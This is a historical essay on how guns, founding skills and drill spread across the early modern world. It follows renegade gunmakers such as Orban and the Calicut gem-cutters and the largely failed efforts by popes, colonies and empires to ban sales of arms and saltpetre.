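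The Haudenosaunee bargained successfully for about 120 years, from the 1640s to the fall of French Canada, by playing rival empires against each other with great skill. But they could not make the rivalry last, and it ended in a war whose outcome they could influence but not control.

### The four steps

Native gunmen were active in New England by 1628, and the Mohawks had guns by about 1640, some thirty years after they first faced them. The Mohawks went from buying their first guns to using them on a mass scale within a few years, whereas Japan took thirty to fifty. Guns were in mass use among New England's nations by 1675 and in parts of the South-East by 1715. In most of the South-West, they remained scarce until the mid-nineteenth century because Spanish rules and a weak colonial economy held back the trade.

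None of these nations came to manufacture their own guns. In woodland fighting they could match or beat colonial troops well into the 1760s, but they could rarely take a fort whose garrison was ready for them. They also could not replace their losses as the colonists did. Epidemics kept reducing their numbers, while high birth rates and immigration increased the colonial population.

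## Who carried the knowledge across borders?

Examining a finished gun taught people little about how to make one. Native gunsmiths in New England could repair guns but not forge barrels, and the smiths on Tanegashima had Portuguese matchlocks to copy but still needed help from a visiting blacksmith. Rulers who wanted guns therefore looked for people who had made or fired them.

### What a captured gun could not teach

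Casting a bronze cannon took weeks, and the founder could ruin it at almost every stage. He shaped a full-size model of the gun, built a thick clay mould around it and removed the model. He fixed a clay-covered iron bar along the middle of the mould to leave room for the bore. He dried the mould over fires, because any water left inside would turn to steam when the metal went in. Then he melted roughly nine parts copper with one part tin. Too much tin made the gun brittle, and too little left the bore soft enough for shot to wear it away. The metal also had to be hot enough to fill the mould in one pour. If it cooled too soon or trapped gas, the barrel had hidden cavities and might burst.

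The owner of a captured cannon could measure it but could not tell how long the mould had dried or how hot the furnace had been. A manual could give him the proportions of copper and tin, but founders judged how hot the metal was by its colour and how it moved.

Judging powder and aiming a gun also took practice. Many people knew the recipe for gunpowder, but fewer could tell whether the saltpetre was pure. One common test was to burn a pinch of powder on paper. Good powder flashed quickly and left little residue. A gunner also had to learn how much of each batch to load and how high to raise the barrel for a given distance, and both varied from gun to gun.

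Craftsmen in Europe sold these skills openly. Peifer describes Flemish, German and Italian gunmakers offering their guns and expertise throughout Christendom. Some also worked for Muslim rulers.

### Orban and the guns of 1453

Early in 1452 Orban, a Hungarian metal founder, arrived in Constantinople and offered to cast large bronze guns for the Christian emperor, Constantine XI. HistoryNet calls Orban one of a growing band of technical mercenaries in the Balkans. The emperor could not afford the guns, according to Macmillan's *1453 in Constantinople*, and Orban went over to the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. Gibbon, in *Reign Of Mahomet The Second, Extinction Of Eastern Empire*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century history of Rome, adds that Orban had almost starved in the emperor's service.

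In Gibbon's account, Orban promised Mehmed a gun that could break the walls of Babylon, but said the sultan's own engineers would have to position and operate it. He cast it at Adrianople in three months. If this is right, Mehmed hired a gun founder but relied on Ottoman gunners to use what he made.

According to the traditional account, repeated in the University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453*, Orban's gun was 27 feet long and could throw a 600-pound stone more than a mile. Sixty oxen and over 400 men dragged it 150 miles to the city. But it was one of about seventy guns, and the largest of them were highly inaccurate. The Ottomans were also already casting cannon before Orban arrived. In *The Siege of Constantinople, 1453* (1954 translation), Kritovoulos, a Greek historian of the time, writes that Mehmed consulted "cannon-makers", in the plural, and Peifer writes that the sultan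 hired Germans as well as Hungarians.

Ágoston (2013), in *War-Winning Weapons?*, lists the siege of Constantinople among the Ottoman victories that general histories often credit to firearms, and questions how decisive the guns were. Numbers and supply probably mattered more than any single giant gun. Mehmed had to feed a large army and keep seventy guns firing through a 57-day siege, which the emperor could not have done even if he had kept Orban. The defenders had some smaller cannon, but the recoil damaged the old walls beneath them.

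### The Milanese gem-cutters of Calicut

The record of two deserters to Calicut, a port on the south-west coast of India, is unusually full. In 1503 Calicut's ruler, the zamorin, was at war with the Portuguese and their ally, the ruler of Cochin. John Maria and Peter Anthony, two gem-cutters from Milan who had come to India with Vasco da Gama, were working at the Portuguese trading post in Cochin. As the zamorin's army approached, they defected to him and offered to make guns like those of the Portuguese. Castaneda writes in his sixteenth-century chronicle, *History of the Discovery and Conquest of India by the Portuguese*, that the zamorin rewarded them richly.

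An eyewitness cited in *The Zamorin's Italian mercenaries* (Maddy, 2009), a blog post on the history of the region, said that the zamorin had previously owned two cannon that nobody knew how to load or aim. In *Voyages and Travels in Egypt, Syria, Arabia, Persia, and India*, the Italian traveller Verthema describes meeting two Italian gem-cutters in 1505 and hearing that they had made more than 400 guns, large and small, or about three a week for two and a half years. Two gem-cutters could hardly have done this alone, so if the figure is anywhere near correct, local metalworkers must have done most of the casting. Southern India had a long tradition of working in bronze, which would have made them quick to learn. Verthema says the Italians taught people in Calicut to make and use guns, and that he saw them hand over a mould for a large brass cannon. By Maddy's account, they also trained fifteen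 men to shoot.

The guns helped the zamorin less than he had hoped. In April 1504 his army tried to force a crossing near Cochin. On the Italians' advice, his men built a battery of five guns opposite a Portuguese ship and hung bags of cotton on the sides of their boats to stop shot. Castaneda calls it a miracle that the battery did no harm at such close range, and says the Portuguese guns were "better served". He was celebrating a Portuguese victory, and he contradicts himself by saying that the enemy's iron balls did no more damage than stones thrown by hand, but also that they tore the Portuguese barricades to pieces. His remark about the gunners is still believable, because the zamorin's men had practised for a year at most, and it took them longer to learn to aim guns than to acquire them.

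Maddy reports that the Portuguese kept asking for the two men back and that the zamorin refused. The pair also seem to have been an issue in peace talks later in 1504. When the talks failed, a Portuguese fleet bombarded Calicut for a day and a half and left more than 300 dead, according to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*. Force had not worked, so in late 1505 the viceroy, at Verthema's request, offered the Italians a pardon, a safe conduct and money for the journey.

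They accepted but delayed their escape to pack. Verthema lists their goods as a diamond worth 35,000 crowns, 2,000 rubies, 1,500 gold coins, four guns and three monkeys. One of their slaves informed on them. The zamorin was reluctant to believe the slave, but the city's Muslim merchants paid a religious leader 100 gold pieces to have them killed, and his followers killed them early in 1506.

By then Calicut could send guns to sea without them. On 4 March, the day news of the murders reached the Portuguese at Cannanore, a Calicut fleet of 208 vessels sailed with guns made in the European manner. But the zamorin still wanted foreign founders. Maddy writes that four Venetians settled in the city between about 1505 and 1507 and cast cannon for him.

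### How many renegades were there?

The two gem-cutters were part of a much larger movement. Scammell (1992), in *European Exiles, Renegades and Outlaws and the Maritime Economy of Asia c.1500–1750*, finds such men everywhere from the Persian Gulf to the Pacific. Some were there before the Portuguese. In 1501, the Portuguese met an Italian who had sailed Asian seas for twenty-five years. By one modern estimate, at least 5,000 Portuguese in Asia lived outside their government's control at a time when it had only a few thousand soldiers there.

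Many of these soldiers left because they were paid late and could earn more elsewhere. Magalhães de Castro, in *Great Figures of the Missionary Work*, describes the soldiers of Goa as usually underpaid and sometimes dependent on help from foreigners to survive. Others were escaping harsh punishment for real or alleged crimes. The government could threaten the rulers who employed these men, but it was easier to pardon the men themselves.

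Scammell considers these men very important but notes that they are often anonymous. His subject is trade and seafaring, so his evidence shows how many Europeans were available for hire, but not how many of them could cast a cannon.

### Jesuits at the Beijing foundry

In the early 1640s, with the Ming dynasty close to collapse, the emperor ordered Johann Adam Schall, a German Jesuit missionary, to cast cannon in Beijing. Schall, an astronomer who was helping to reform the calendar, objected that he knew about guns only from books. He still oversaw the casting of about twenty heavy guns and helped a Chinese scholar write a treatise on gunnery.

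Schall worked in a city whose craftsmen already knew how to build a mould and run a furnace, because Chinese workshops had been copying European guns since the 1520s. He probably contributed mainly measurements, such as how thick the barrel should be for a given bore and how much powder to load. People who already have the manual skills can learn these well from a book, so his success is weak evidence that books alone could teach gunfounding.

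The guns came too late for the Ming, who lost Beijing in 1644. Thirty years later the Qing emperor Kangxi faced a revolt in the south and needed cannon light enough to carry over mountains. He asked Ferdinand Verbiest, a Flemish Jesuit who had succeeded Schall as court astronomer, to make them. Verbiest protested that weapons were no business of a priest, but he supervised the making of several hundred guns. He had good reason to comply, because the mission depended on the emperor's goodwill and the Qing authorities had imprisoned both him and Schall in the 1660s during a campaign against Christianity. Qing gunnery kept its quality for about seventy years after Verbiest died in 1688, so it did not depend on having a Jesuit in charge.

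### Dutchmen in Korea

The Korean court got its European experts by accident and refused to let them leave. In 1627 Koreans captured the Dutch sailor Jan Weltevree and two shipmates, who had gone ashore for water. The court put them in its musketeer corps, the Military Training Agency. The shipmates died in the Manchu invasion of 1636–37, but Weltevree married, took a Korean name and became an officer. Korean writers credit him with helping to make large European-style cannon, though they give little detail. Korean workshops were already making muskets when he arrived, so he did not introduce them.

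In 1653 a Dutch ship was wrecked on the island of Jeju, and the court sent Weltevree to question the 36 survivors. He had almost forgotten his own language. According to Hendrick Hamel, the ship's bookkeeper, Weltevree warned them that the king never allowed foreigners to leave. The king made them musketeers in Seoul, then banished them to the south after two appealed to a visiting Manchu envoy for help. Eight escaped by boat to Japan in 1666.

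Hamel's journal describes guard duty, chores and invitations from curious nobles, but contains little about teaching. Most of the survivors were ordinary seamen who could fire a musket, a skill thousands of Koreans already had.

### Bonneval and de Tott in Istanbul

By the eighteenth century the Ottomans were seeking advisers who could train whole units. One was Claude-Alexandre de Bonneval, a French count who had served Louis XIV, fallen into disgrace and then spent almost twenty years in the Habsburg army. He quarrelled with his superiors there too, and in 1729 he arrived at the Ottoman court. Aksan explains that a foreigner could not serve the court at that time without converting to Islam. Bonneval converted, became a pasha and reformed the corps that fired mortars, short guns that lobbed bombs over walls.

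François de Tott, a Hungarian in French service, helped the Ottoman sultan organise mobile artillery during the war of 1768–74. He did not have to convert to Islam, which made men like him easier to recruit but also made it easier for them to go home, as de Tott did. The first light field guns cast for Ottoman service date from 1774. This fits his account of his work, though much else in his memoirs fits the evidence less well.

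The Ottomans needed de Tott's help about twenty-five years after Bonneval's death in 1747, which suggests that Bonneval's reforms had limited lasting effect. Aksan describes a "self-imposed amnesia" after the war of 1736–39, when the Ottomans stopped learning from their battles as they once had. But mobile artillery was newer than anything Bonneval had taught, so the mortar corps may have remembered his lessons well and still been out of date.

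After another defeat by Russia and Austria, the Ottomans also sent their own people to learn. Ebubekir Ratib Efendi went to Vienna as envoy in the early 1790s with 112 men, including translators, mapmakers and draughtsmen. They compiled a huge report on the Habsburg state and army and brought back crates of books. Envoys could choose what to study, so a ruler who sent them did not have to rely on whatever a hired renegade happened to know.

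### Did the skill outlast the expert?

Foreign experts made the most lasting difference where they taught people who already had related skills, as on Tanegashima and in Calicut. The Manchus kept the skills of Kong Youde's gunners by permanently absorbing the men into their army.

The skill was much less secure where foreigners remained a separate group, like de Boigne's European officers in Sindhia's army or the renegades whom Morocco sent across the Sahara. Mehmet Ali, the governor of Egypt, paid French veterans well to rebuild his army in the early nineteenth century. Aksan thinks this was one reason it repeatedly beat the forces of the sultan, Mahmud II, although Mahmud transformed his own army with very little foreign advice.

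Experts could save a motivated ruler years of trial and error, but they were of little use to a government that felt no need for them, as Korea's long delay in adopting the matchlock showed.

The sources probably exaggerate even this contribution. Europeans wrote most of the accounts and were more interested in other Europeans. De Tott's memoirs, which Aksan considers exaggerated and partly invented, went through at least twenty-five editions, and Napoleon consulted them. Yet historians ignored Ratib Efendi's report until recently, and they know almost nothing about Hüsrev Pasha, who directed the Ottoman military reforms of the 1820s and 1830s. Verthema names both gem-cutters at Calicut, and even John Maria's infant son, but he doesn't name anyone they taught.

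## Could suppliers hold back weapons and powder?

A ruler who had hired a good cannon founder still needed metal and gunpowder, and foreigners often controlled the supply of one or the other. For centuries popes, kings and colonial assemblies tried to exploit this by forbidding their subjects to sell arms to people they feared, sometimes on pain of death. Most of these bans failed, although shortages of powder occasionally did serious harm.

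### Why saltpetre was scarce

Gunpowder is mostly saltpetre, which is much harder to find than the other two ingredients. Anyone with wood can make charcoal, and the powder needs only a little sulphur. Saltpetre forms in soil where dung, urine and other waste decay, but it dissolves easily, so in a rainy country much of it washes away. European governments therefore sent men to dig it out of stables, cellars and dovecotes. In England these "saltpetremen" could tear up the floors of private houses, and householders detested them.

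Northern India had many people and cattle, and a long dry season that left saltpetre as a crust on the ground. Its best source was Bihar, on the Ganges. *The political economy of the Ganga River* (Jha 2013) cites a 1688 report that implies an output of 127,238 *man* of refined saltpetre a year, or roughly 4,300 tonnes. That is about 27 times the weight of powder that the two main works near Istanbul made in a year. Only about 17 per cent of the saltpetre stayed in India, where people also used it to cool drinks, protect grain, work metal and make fireworks.

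Most of the rest left by sea. Frey (2009), in *The Indian Saltpeter Trade, the Military Revolution, and the Rise of Britain*, stresses how much British power owed to this supply. The saltpetre also served as ballast, and Frey estimates that it filled 16 per cent of the cargo space on ships from the East Indies. *The Nitrate That Shaped the World*, a thesis on the trade, argues that Europe never had enough saltpetre of its own, and that Indian supplies went into the powder that Europeans sold in Africa and North America. Asante soldiers may therefore have relied on saltpetre from Bihar as well as guns from Birmingham.

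The Mughals controlled the world's best source of saltpetre but hardly tried to restrict its sale. Jha finds only a couple of instances in which they obstructed European buyers. They did not organise a regular supply for themselves either. In 1732 the nawab, or governor, at Patna wanted 500 *man* from the Dutch for his powder mill, and in 1744 horsemen came to the English trading post and demanded 20,000. Jha concludes that the Mughals relied mainly on cavalry and that historians should hesitate to call theirs a "gunpowder empire". This may go too far, since a governor who could send horsemen to demand saltpetre from European traders had little need to keep his own stock.

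The East India Company guarded Bihar's saltpetre more closely. After its victory in Bengal in 1757 it obtained a monopoly of the trade, and France ran short of powder during the Seven Years' War (1756–63). In 1775 the French government reorganised its powder supply under a small group that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. They increased domestic production so much that France had powder to spare for the American rebels less than twenty years after Britain took control of the best source of saltpetre.

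### Metal and foundries

Cannon were harder to make than handguns, so suppliers had a better chance of withholding them. A smith with an ordinary forge could make a musket barrel once someone had taught him how. A bronze cannon required a large furnace and hundreds of kilograms of copper and tin, which seldom came from the same place. Peifer describes a trade that brought copper from central Europe and tin from England, Spain and Germany to foundries in Nuremberg, Lyon, Bolzano and Antwerp. Iron ore was far more common, but few founders outside Europe could cast large iron guns. A foundry also needed regular orders to stay in business, and only a state or a rich town could provide them.

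England had one of the best iron-gun industries, and from 1574 Elizabeth I's government tried to stop founders from exporting cannon without a licence. Smugglers still sold English guns abroad, including to Spain. In 1601 Sir Walter Raleigh complained to Parliament that one English ship had once been able to beat ten Spanish ones, but that England's own cannon had made the two sides nearly equal. He was exaggerating, but the government had clearly failed to keep the guns at home, even though the foundries were in England.

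How much a supplier could withhold depended on the buyer's own resources:

| Buyers | Saltpetre and powder | Guns | What outsiders could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India | Abundant saltpetre | Made handguns and bronze cannon | Very little |
| Ottoman Empire | Enough powder until the mid-eighteenth century | Made both | Tin |
| Morocco | Enough saltpetre to export | Made cannon from the 1530s | Metal, shot and ship timber |
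| Japan | Much saltpetre imported | Made handguns but few large cannon | Saltpetre, lead and heavy guns |
| West African coast | Little or none | Bought all their guns | Guns and powder |
| Native nations of eastern North America | None | Repaired guns but could not make barrels | Guns, powder and lead |

Japan imported saltpetre for gunpowder from China and South-East Asia, often through smugglers because the Ming government forbade its export. By the end of the sixteenth century, villagers in the mountains of central Japan were also producing saltpetre for a local lord. A Chinese ban could therefore make powder more expensive in Japan but could not stop the country from getting it.

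The Chinese had tried this long before. In 1073 the Song dynasty banned its subjects from selling saltpetre or sulphur across the border to the Liao, its northern rival. The Jin then conquered the Liao and in 1126 attacked the Song capital, Kaifeng, where the defenders used gunpowder bombs against them. The Jin withdrew and came back a few months later with bombs of their own. The ban on sales had not prevented this because captured Song craftsmen made the bombs for them.

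### The popes, English tin and Moroccan saltpetre

In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in Rome, forbade Christians to supply Muslims with arms, iron or timber for ships. Offenders faced excommunication and the loss of their property, and anyone who captured them could keep them as slaves. Later popes repeated the ban, and by the second half of the sixteenth century it also covered tin and other metals.

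The penalties sounded severe, but the popes had no ships or customs officers of their own in most ports to enforce them. They also sold merchants licences to trade with Muslim countries, which made it harder to tell legal cargoes from illegal ones. Orban and other founders who needed work took jobs with Mehmed II despite the ban.

The Reformation weakened the ban further. The pope excommunicated Elizabeth I in 1570, so her subjects had little more to fear from him. English merchants began selling tin to the Ottomans, who mined plenty of copper but had to import tin. The Spanish ambassador in London, Bernardino de Mendoza, reported around 1580 that the Turks could not cast their guns without this tin and that the English made a huge profit on it. Mendoza wanted his king to see England as an enemy of Christendom, but he was right about the tin.

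England's trade with Morocco was closer to an exchange of military supplies. English merchants had been visiting Morocco since 1551, and in 1577 Elizabeth sent one of them, Edmund Hogan, to the sultan Abd al-Malik. The sultan had saltpetre, which England badly needed for gunpowder, and he wanted iron cannonballs in return. Portugal protested, and Elizabeth's government denied that it was arming Muslims. The next year Abd al-Malik's army destroyed the army of King Sebastian of Portugal at Alcácer Quibir.

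Nobody knows how much English shot the Moroccans fired in that battle, and they had other sources of munitions, so the trade cannot explain the result. But England had no reason to end the trade. A papal ban required Christian merchants to give up profit for the good of all Christians, and by obeying it England would also have lost part of its own powder supply. In 1585 Elizabeth formalized the trade by giving a company of merchants and courtiers a monopoly on it.

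### Bans in Asian waters

The Portuguese crown also forbade its subjects to sell arms to Muslims and other non-Christians. To avoid Portuguese attacks, Asian captains had to buy a pass, which usually barred them from carrying weapons and war materials. The crown could enforce these rules near its forts, but not on the long coasts between them. Its own badly paid soldiers were the biggest source of leaks. The ban also came too late for places such as Goa, which already had skilled gunsmiths.

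Portuguese traders sold the first matchlocks in Japan to a local lord, thousands of kilometres from the nearest official who might have objected. Japanese buyers soon wanted to control the supply. In 1567 Ōtomo Sōrin, a lord on Kyushu, asked the Jesuit bishop in Macao to send him saltpetre every year and keep it from his enemies. He offered to pay well and pointed out that he protected Christians.

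The Jesuits had similar reasons to choose sides. In 1580 they gave lead, saltpetre and food to the lord of Arima, a new convert whose castle was under attack. His defeat would have ended their mission in his lands. Refusing to arm anyone would have left the Church's allies vulnerable to their neighbours, who could buy from other traders.

In 1621 Japan imposed its own ban, when the shogun's government forbade Dutch and English merchants to take weapons or Japanese soldiers out of the country. The Dutch had been using Japan as a supply base for their wars against Spain and Portugal. They protested but largely obeyed, because they could trade there only with the shogun's permission. Some weapons still got out, and in 1667 the government executed Itō Kozaemon, a rich merchant from Hakata, for smuggling arms to Korea. The ban was probably the best enforced of the period, because a single government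 controlled the ports and could punish both sellers and foreign buyers.

### Death penalties in the American colonies

No such government existed in eastern North America. Its colonies passed some of the harshest laws against selling guns, and then passed them again:

| Date | Colony | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1619 | Virginia | Hanging |
| 1633–41 | Massachusetts | A fine of at least £10 |
| 1639 | New Netherland | Death |
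| 1645 | New Netherland | Death, and loss of the ship |
| 1657 | Virginia | Prison and loss of property |
| 1659 | Virginia | None: the colony allowed the trade |
| 1665 | Virginia | 10,000 pounds of tobacco or two years in prison; a second offence was a felony |

Virginia's first assembly made it treason to sell or give an Indian any gun, shot or powder, with no possibility of mercy, according to Liberty Fund's *Laws enacted by the First General Assembly of Virginia*. A colonist who gave an Indian a mastiff or a greyhound was fined only £5. But the assembly also let every free man trade with the Indians in other goods, which gave hundreds of people the opportunity to break the law in private.

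The English crown also tried to stop illicit arms sales in New England. *America and West Indies*, a summary of English state papers on British History Online, records a royal proclamation of November 1622 against unlicensed traders who sold weapons to Native people and trained them in their use. It had little effect. In September 1630 backers of the New England plantation asked for it to be renewed, because about 1,000 colonists feared attack by neighbours whom the summary describes as armed through "a most pernicious trade with interlopers". The summary also records a new royal proclamation that November. The interlopers were mostly fishermen and traders who sailed along the coast, sold what they had and left.

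Massachusetts also fined people for mending an Indian's gun. It later let its treasurer license some sellers, but withdrew this power on 9 July 1675, a few weeks after King Philip's War began. By March 1681 the colony was again warning people who misunderstood the law and were ready to break it, in a notice catalogued as the Massachusetts General Court's *At a sessions of the General Court held at Boston*.

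### New Netherland's smugglers

Dutch records show most clearly why such laws failed. The colony's ordinance of March 1639, printed in New Amsterdam History Center's *Dutch colonial council minutes, 31 March 1639*, set the death penalty for sellers and a reward of 50 guilders for informers. According to the ordinance itself, the sellers included servants of the West India Company, which ran the colony. The reward was too small to compete with the trade. A Mohawk might pay twenty beaver skins for a gun, and at seven or eight guilders each the skins were worth around 150 guilders, so a man who knew of a sale could earn more by asking for a share than by informing.

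In February 1645, during a war with the colony's Native neighbours, the Dutch colonial council renewed the ban. According to its minutes of 23 February, the colony's enemies now had more powder than the colony did and were getting it from nations friendly to the Dutch. The colony would lose these friends if it stopped supplying them, but it could not prevent them from passing powder on. The king of France had also complained to the Dutch government that the arms sales were doing his subjects much harm.

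Three years later the council caught two partners. Jacob Reynsen bought guns, powder and lead in Manhattan and shipped them up the Hudson to Jacob Schermerhoorn, who sold them to the Indians at Fort Orange. Some of the guns came from the Company's smith, who was supposed to be cleaning and repairing them. When the smith informed on him, Reynsen wrote to his partner, "Hide the guns, or otherwise there might be trouble." The penalty under the ordinance was death. But the Dutch colonial council minutes of 9 July 1648 record that "several honest persons" spoke up for the two men, and the council instead banished them for five years and confiscated their goods. The smith had to work for a year in the Company's forge.

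The council announced that it would show no such mercy again. O'Callaghan's *Laws and Ordinances of New Netherland, 1638-1674* lists a renewal of the death penalty that same year and another ban in 1652. Yet Governor Stuyvesant, who had signed the two sentences, gave way to the Mohawks in 1654 and let them have a moderate supply.

The death penalty was hard to impose partly because the colony had only a few thousand people, and hanging a well-connected trader would have made many enemies. But a penalty that judges will not impose deters hardly anyone, and a trader who saw Reynsen keep his life could reasonably decide to take the risk.

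### Virginia changes its mind twice

Virginia's assembly reasoned that if the Indians would be armed anyway, the colony might as well take the profit. Hening's *The Statutes at Large* records the ban of 1657. In March 1659 the assembly allowed Indians within their own lands to carry the guns they already had, and a separate act opened the trade in guns, powder and shot to everyone from April 1660. The second act, transcribed by the genealogy site USGenWeb, gave two reasons: English and foreign neighbours were already selling as much as the Indians could afford, and those neighbours were taking Virginia's beaver trade.

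The argument was sound for Virginia on its own, but every other colony could make the same one. Suppose five colonies each keep to a ban in nine years out of ten. If they act independently, all five keep to it in only about six years out of ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice they would do worse, because one colony's sales give the others a reason to start selling too.

England conquered New Netherland in 1664, removing Virginia's main competitor. The assembly restored the ban in October 1665. In the act, whose text is also on USGenWeb, the assembly thanked the king and providence for taking away "those envious neighbours" and said that only Virginians could now supply the Indians. Virginia was short of arms for its own people, which gave it a second reason to stop selling.

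The assembly was too optimistic. In 1674 Henry Woodward, an agent of the new colony of Carolina, visited the Westos and found them well supplied with guns from the north, probably from Virginia. The foreign rival was gone, but Virginia's own traders could still reach Native towns far beyond the nearest magistrate. Carolina then became another supplier, so a ban that one colony might have enforced in 1665 would have needed two colonies to enforce it ten years later.

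### The Brussels Act of 1890

The suppliers finally reached a common agreement in July 1890, when seventeen states, including all the main colonial powers, signed the Brussels Act, a treaty against the African slave trade. It restricted the import of firearms and ammunition into the part of Africa between 20° north and 22° south. Governments had to keep imported arms in public warehouses and release modern rifles only to approved people. They could still let Africans buy flintlocks and ordinary trade powder in many areas.

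The signatories did want to fight the slave trade, but they also had a selfish reason to restrict rifle sales. They had divided much of the African coast among themselves and were sending soldiers inland, where they might face any rifles that merchants sold. Dutch traders on the Hudson had often armed people who fought other countries' colonies, but by 1890 a colonial government that allowed rifle sales was more likely to be arming its own future enemies.

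The restrictions also mattered more because of their timing. In 1700, a musket fifty years out of date put its owner at little disadvantage, but by 1890 a soldier with a flintlock was at an enormous disadvantage against one with the newest rifle. A European soldier with a magazine rifle could fire several accurate shots in the time his opponent needed to reload once. By leaving the flintlock trade open, the signatories let African rulers stay armed with weapons that could no longer win a battle against the signatories' armies.

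Guns still got past the treaty's controls, because each government policed its own territory and some had little control over theirs. Many modern guns had also already arrived before 1890. Samori Ture, who ruled an empire near the upper Niger, bought breech-loading rifles through the British colony of Sierra Leone and had his smiths copy them by hand. His workshops could not make enough guns and ammunition to replace all his purchases, and the French captured him in 1898.

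Ethiopia escaped the restrictions almost entirely. Italy supplied Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, with thousands of rifles because it hoped to control him as an ally. It also claimed that a treaty with him had made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, and as protector it brought the country into the Brussels Act as a state with the right to import arms. Menelik rejected the Italian claim and kept buying weapons, especially from French merchants on the Red Sea coast. France was happy to see its rival Italy in difficulty, and Russia also sent Menelik help.

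On 1 March 1896, at Adwa in northern Ethiopia, Menelik met an Italian army of about 17,700 men with around 100,000 of his own. Most of his men had rifles, and Italy had been one of his first large suppliers of weapons. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of the Italian army's men and captured many more, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. Menelik could hardly have won so completely with spears and flintlocks, though his numbers and Italian mistakes also contributed a great deal.

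### When was delay enough?

Bans rarely worked against people who could make their own guns and powder. Papal bans did not stop the Ottomans from building one of the largest artillery forces in the world, and the Portuguese could not have disarmed Japan once its smiths had learned to close the end of a barrel with a screw. Withholding a single ingredient did more harm, but only until the buyer found another source or learned to produce it.

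A supplier that could cut off powder had a strong advantage in a short war against people who made neither guns nor powder, because soldiers use up powder with every shot. Metacom's allies and the besiegers of Detroit both ran short within months. In both wars, a single power had closed off most other sources of supply, and other problems contributed to the outcome. Withholding new guns took much longer to have an effect because the old ones lasted for years.

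The suppliers' aims mattered as much as the length of the delay. The colonial powers in Africa conquered most of the continent within about twenty years of signing the Brussels Act, so even a ban that let some weapons through could help them for as long as they needed it. The Dutch in New Netherland wanted a longer-lasting effect. Brodhead's *History of the State of New York* includes a proposal to forbid arms sales so that the Indians would never become strong enough to do the colony more harm. That would have required every neighbouring colony to refuse them arms for generations.

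Spain came closest to keeping up such a refusal. Its laws forbade the sale of arms to Native people from the early sixteenth century, and guns stayed scarce in much of the South-West. But Spain could restrain only its own subjects. In Florida, English Carolina armed the other side, while Spain had kept the people it most needed to defend its frontier short of guns.

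## Why did muskets spread faster than drill and finance?

No supplier could withhold drill for long. After 1607 anyone could buy a picture manual of Dutch musket exercises, and unemployed European officers would teach them for pay. Yet European rulers were slow to adopt drill, and some rulers elsewhere who armed thousands of men with guns took another century or more to form infantry that could load, fire and move together as the best European regiments did.

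### What drill required

Merchants could deliver muskets ready to use, but soldiers needed long service to learn drill. By the late 1590s, new recruits to the Dutch army practised two or three times a week, according to Parker in *From the House of Orange to the House of Bush*. Men who went home for the harvest could not keep this up, so a ruler had to keep them in service by paying them regularly, in peace as well as in war.

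Drill also needed officers who would take instruction. When a Dutch captain got an exercise wrong, the army's commander, Maurice of Nassau, corrected him in person, which many noblemen elsewhere would have taken as an insult. The soldiers needed standard weapons, since men with different guns cannot easily load to the same commands. In 1599 Maurice and his cousin Willem Lodewijk sent gunmakers five model muskets to copy. The men also needed food and enough powder to practise with.

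Most of these costs recurred every year. In England in the 1630s, a foot soldier earned eight pence a day, or about £1 a month, and a musket with its rest and powder charges also cost about £1. If the musket lasted twenty years, the wages of the man who carried it came to about 240 times its price. A ruler could buy muskets with one good year's revenue or a captured treasury, but he needed reliable taxes or loans to keep a drilled army.

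### From proposal to battlefield

The idea of the countermarch was older than the Dutch letter of 1594. *La contromarcia olandese* (Pezzolo, 2022) quotes a plan that Giordano Orsini, the commander of Venice's infantry, sent to his government in November 1563. Orsini wanted militiamen to practise the countermarch in four ranks, ten feet apart, with five feet between one man and the next. Writers in Savoy and Rome described similar exercises in 1567 and 1583.

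Willem Lodewijk got the idea from ancient books. He had been drilling his own regiment in the Roman manner since 1590, which many people found strange and laughable. In his letter to Maurice, he adapted an exercise that a Greek author, Aelian, had described for men throwing spears and javelins, and drew rows of dots to show where each rank should walk. He expected Maurice to laugh, but also asked him to keep the method secret from the English commander in Dutch service. According to *The Military Revolution*, a page on the University of Oregon's website, he proposed six ranks, but the Dutch at first needed ten to keep up constant fire. Their men presumably reloaded more slowly than he had hoped.

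Maurice tried his exercises with about a hundred men, then with several hundred, and in August 1595 with at least 2,000. Rearming the troops took longer. In 1601 only 26 per cent of the men in Willem Lodewijk's elite regiment had muskets, and another 31 per cent still carried the lighter arquebus. The share with muskets passed 50 per cent in one Zeeland regiment in 1607.

The Dutch had one major chance to use the countermarch in open battle, at Nieuwpoort in Flanders in July 1600. Parker thinks they did use it, because a soldier on the Spanish side saw 4,000 musketeers in a single block and another witness described constant fire. This inference is reasonable, but the English commander wrote that the ground had made his men's skill in manoeuvre useless. The Dutch won but still had to retreat. Willem Lodewijk then urged Maurice to avoid battles, and Parker notes that the republic fought no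 more land battles for decades. His next clear example of successful volley fire is the Swedish victory at Breitenfeld, in Germany, in September 1631, 37 years after the letter and 68 years after Orsini's plan.

Parker also says that the Dutch system "quickly spread", and the instructions did. The manual of 1607 came out in Dutch and English at the same time, and Danish, French and German versions soon followed. Few rulers, however, had troops who served long enough to use it. Parker argues that earlier writers could only describe the method, whereas Willem Lodewijk could put it into practice. Pezzolo casts some doubt on this contrast by quoting an English soldier who wrote in 1598 that he had seen Italian and Spanish troops fire volleys in another way. If he was right, the Dutch were less far ahead than their reputation suggests, but other Europeans had still taken decades to make the practice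 routine.

### The Janissaries' power to refuse

The Ottomans had a permanent, salaried infantry long before the Dutch did, and Kadercan argues that this early start hindered their adoption of European drill. In his theory, an army can block reform if its men think of themselves as one body with common interests and the ruler depends on them to stay in power.

The Janissaries met both conditions. Most had trained together since boyhood and lived in barracks, and their officers rose from the ranks. Most of the corps was stationed in Istanbul, and because the throne did not pass automatically to the eldest son, a prince needed their support. Between 1617 and 1730, seven of the ten reigns ended in the sultan's removal.

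The palace corps also grew, from 11,000 or 12,000 men in 1527 to nearly 54,000 in 1660, and its share of all state salaries doubled to 47 per cent. In 1622 the Janissaries suspected Osman II of planning to replace them, and he became the first reigning sultan to be murdered. Around 1700 a grand vizier cut the corps from 70,000 men to 34,000, but within months of his fall in 1702 it was back above 53,000. In the 1730s Mahmud I wanted to expand Bonneval's mortar corps to 10,000 men, but the Janissaries objected and it stayed at 300.

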